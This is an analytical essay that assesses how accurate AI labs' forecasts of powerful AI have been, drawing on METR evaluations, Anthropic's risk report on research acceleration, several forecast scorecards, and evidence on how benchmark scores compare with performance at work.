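Anthropic expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, and that forecast is still open. If "early 2027" means the first quarter, the forecast period ends on 31 March 2027.

The results in mathematics support the claim that AI can match Nobel Prize winners intellectually, at least in one field, but Anthropic's definition requires this in most disciplines. A commenter on jessicata's list points out that the definition is less demanding than it sounds, because Anthropic described AI that can work on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, while Nobel-level discoveries usually take years.

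Working alone for weeks looks like the hardest requirement. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects lasting several weeks. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR's tasks weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

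A rough calculation shows how close the date could be. If the 16 hours that METR measured for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in spring 2026 doubles every four months, then a year later it will be

16 × 2³ = 128 hours

or just over three working weeks. Progress at that rate would satisfy "weeks" by about the deadline, but only at a 50% success rate and on tasks tidy enough for METR to score.

METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled suggests that progress is also getting faster. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away.

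It may be hard to tell when the definition has been met. The title of METR's latest capability update describes abilities relevant to AI research as improving fast and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). On present evidence, late 2026 looks too early for systems to meet the definition, and early 2027 is possible but unlikely, because systems that still need frequent human help with half-day tasks would have to become dependable on work lasting weeks.

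Several other forecasts have also not reached their deadlines. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 (Gizmodo, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). The deadline for Altman's AGI forecast is January 2029. Gizmodo contrasts such forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. That scenario includes Pulitzer-worthy novels and new cures for cancer, so the panel could be right to doubt it even if Amodei's or Altman's forecast comes true.

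### Three attempts at keeping score

Todd's October 2026 assessment is the most favourable to the labs. He concludes that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but "only a little", while almost everyone else expected slower progress than occurred. His rule of thumb is that events the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

The rule allows a forecast to take one to three times as long as predicted, so a late forecast can't easily break it. Amodei's forecast about code fits if it means merged code at Anthropic, since he predicted six months and it took roughly 14. OpenAI's forecast of a research intern also fits, at the bottom of the range, because it came true on time. The company's forecast of more significant discoveries doesn't fit, because it predicted a wait of at least 26 months and they came in about ten.

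A six-month forecast that comes true 12 months late has taken three times as long as predicted. Six-month forecasts therefore can't show whether the maximum delay grows with the length of the forecast, and a planner has to make an assumption about this when using longer ones. A March 2025 forecast of powerful AI by the end of 2026 was for 21 months ahead. If leaders' forecasts can take up to three times as long as predicted, powerful AI could come as late as June 2030. If they are at most 12 months late whatever their length, the latest date is the end of 2027.

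AI Forecast Ledger looks much worse for the labs, with one hit in five settled forecasts. Lab leaders made three of the five, and all three missed. The other miss was Hinton's forecast about radiologists. The hit was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the labs, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The bet doesn't show that he expected this to happen, since someone can reasonably bet on an event they think unlikely if the odds are good enough.

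The ledger's unsettled forecasts include those of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who predicts AGI in five to ten years, and Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, who puts human-level AI about a decade away. Longer forecasts like these take years to settle, so the settled record contains mainly the industry's shorter ones. If Hassabis's or LeCun's forecast turns out to be too late, the record will become more balanced, but the current score can't reflect that yet.

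Of the 11 predictions that jessicata evaluated, roughly eight overestimated what would happen and one underestimated it, though she warns that selection contributed to this. Only two of the 11, Musk's and Amodei's, came from heads of labs. Most of the others came from independent researchers and X users, so her count is better evidence about online enthusiasts than about the companies.

She also graded the predictions just as 2025 ended, while Todd had ten more months of results, including the breakthroughs in mathematics. Their verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because a forecast can miss its deadline and still look accurate a year later.

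### When a lab understated its progress

Anthropic may have erred in the opposite direction when it assessed its own research in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) considered whether AI was speeding up the company's work enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, and that this had made research significantly faster.

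In the public version of its report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

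In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a May review, METR (2026) had also criticised the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion and for missing possible acceleration.

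The August report assessed the present, so it can't go into a table of forecast errors. It still matters for forecasting, because a lab that underestimates its current speed will start its projections too low. If a lab projects a year of progress at 1.5 times the old pace and the true pace is twice the old pace, it will forecast only three-quarters of the progress that occurs.

It is uncertain how much Anthropic understated the acceleration. A speed-up of 1.97 is, strictly, less than two, so METR's complaint is mostly about emphasis and unstated uncertainty. Its own estimate of the acceleration has a wide range, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The two factors of two also measure different things, since Anthropic compared the speed of its research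 with what it would be without AI, while METR compared the models' recent improvement with their earlier improvement.

Press coverage blurred the distinction between the speed of AI development and performance on well-specified tasks, the narrower measure that METR estimated. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

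Some people suspect that Anthropic overstates its productivity gains. In a LessWrong discussion that wunan started, participants doubted earlier figures in which heavy Claude users reported a median twofold speed-up, partly because people in a METR study had overestimated how much AI helped them. Staff may therefore exaggerate the speed-up when asked about their own work, while the company plays it down in a safety report.

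### Incentives or inside information?

Critics often argue that the labs' timelines are worthless because of who gives them. jessicata quotes a strong version of this argument from Thane Ruthenis, who expects the labs' AGI timelines to have "~nothing to do with what will actually happen" and thinks there is probably more time than the labs say. These critics reason that a forecast is informative only if the forecaster has something to lose by being wrong. A lab leader who names an early date gets investors' attention immediately, and if the date passes, the leader can say that the milestone meant something else.

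Labs do have information that outsiders lack. They see models months before anyone else does, know how much computing power they have ordered and which experiments are working, and talk to the researchers who will build the next system. Anthropic's private report shows that this advantage is real, because METR needed access to it to reach a judgement that the public version would not support.

Amodei's forecast about code doesn't fully support either side of this argument. It covered the next six months and, on the charitable reading, his own company's use of its own product, so inside information should have been at its most useful. Yet his date was probably at least eight months too early, an error in the direction that helps sell a coding assistant. But AI was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code within 14 months, so it is hard to maintain that his date was unrelated to what happened.

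Other forecasts seemed to go against the commercial incentive. Anthropic had reason to show investors high revenue projections, but actual revenue was already more than twice its best case. OpenAI could have promised major discoveries for 2026 but promised only very small ones. A defender of the incentive theory can answer that companies like to beat their own projections, and that a lab plays down progress in a safety report because crossing a threshold brings scrutiny. Those motives are plausible, but if the theory explains overly fast and overly slow forecasts equally well, it can't be tested unless its supporters say in advance which they expect.

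Lab leaders also say things that a sales motive alone wouldn't explain. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published its research-intern announcement, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Warning about a product's power could also advertise it, but this looks more like sincere belief than salesmanship, though people can sincerely believe a date that is too early.

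The forecasts of the expert panel's industry members barely differ from those of its other experts, although many of the industry members have some inside knowledge and a financial interest in AI. If either factor had a large effect on everyone at a lab, the two groups' forecasts should differ more. Perhaps only chief executives know enough, or gain enough, to affect their forecasts. People who expect AGI soon may also be the ones who end up running AI companies.

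### Capabilities on paper and at work

A lab can correctly forecast its models' test scores and still mislead people about how well the models will perform at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between scores and performance at work is enormous. He uses new internal data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to the research-intern announcement with the same main title, and from Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

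Naam compared estimates of how long a task AI could complete 80% of the time. To get the forecasters' figures, he converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, into METR's task lengths. For the same models, these lengths were 33 times longer than the length OpenAI found in its own researchers' work, and 41 times longer than Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied lengths more than 110 times as long as those at either company.

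Naam also estimated the task length for the best model from any company on 1 September at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which works out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

The twelve-minute figure can be consistent with an intern that can do tasks lasting days because the 80% success standard is so demanding. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their task length at 50% success is probably around two or three hours. Compared with METR's 16 hours for Mythos Preview, the gap is probably at least five to eight times, which is still large but far below 133, although this compares different companies' models.

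Naam acknowledges that the ECI may not be the right measure. His figure of 26.7 hours is converted from that index, not taken from a METR test, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. He also acknowledges that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could help explain why the gap is 133 when he uses the best model from any company but 33 when he compares OpenAI's model with itself, which makes 33 the fairer figure. He would like to check Anthropic's performance directly, but the company hasn't published comparable data, and he calls its redactions of METR's report irresponsible.

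The remaining objection is that some of the tasks are impossible. Researchers may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there or to make an unworkable idea work. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.80/0.85). If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. METR's benchmark tasks, by contrast, have known solutions.

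OpenAI's figures are also hard to compare over time. The company reported in September that its researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks as agents improved. If people keep giving agents harder work, the success rate for tasks of a given length can stay flat while the agents get better. These objections could shrink Naam's ratios considerably, and his claim about slow growth is the more vulnerable one. They are unlikely to remove the gap altogether, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade, and much real research can't be graded that way.

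Naam criticizes METR's chart and outside forecasters, but some lab forecasts rely on the same chart. In June, Anthropic used METR's task lengths when it wrote that AI could become able to do tasks lasting days in 2026. That forecast may well prove right on METR's measure but too early for a researcher who needs the work done properly four times out of five.

The gap is wider still for employment. Hamel and Zanini (2026), in *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, cite a 2026 review by the International Center for Law and Economics, which concluded that most datasets show little evidence of AI causing job losses or wage declines across the economy. The agents Altman forecast may have joined the workforce, but they hadn't visibly displaced workers. This is decent evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026. It has less bearing on the forecast by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that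 models capable of automating any white-collar job were nearly guaranteed by the end of the decade. A company can keep a person in a job long after a machine could do it.

Spending on AI has grown much faster than any effect on jobs. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up partly because Anthropic's share rose. Businesses are clearly finding uses for AI even though agents often fail, so a lab can underestimate its revenue growth in the same year that it overestimates how quickly AI will affect jobs.
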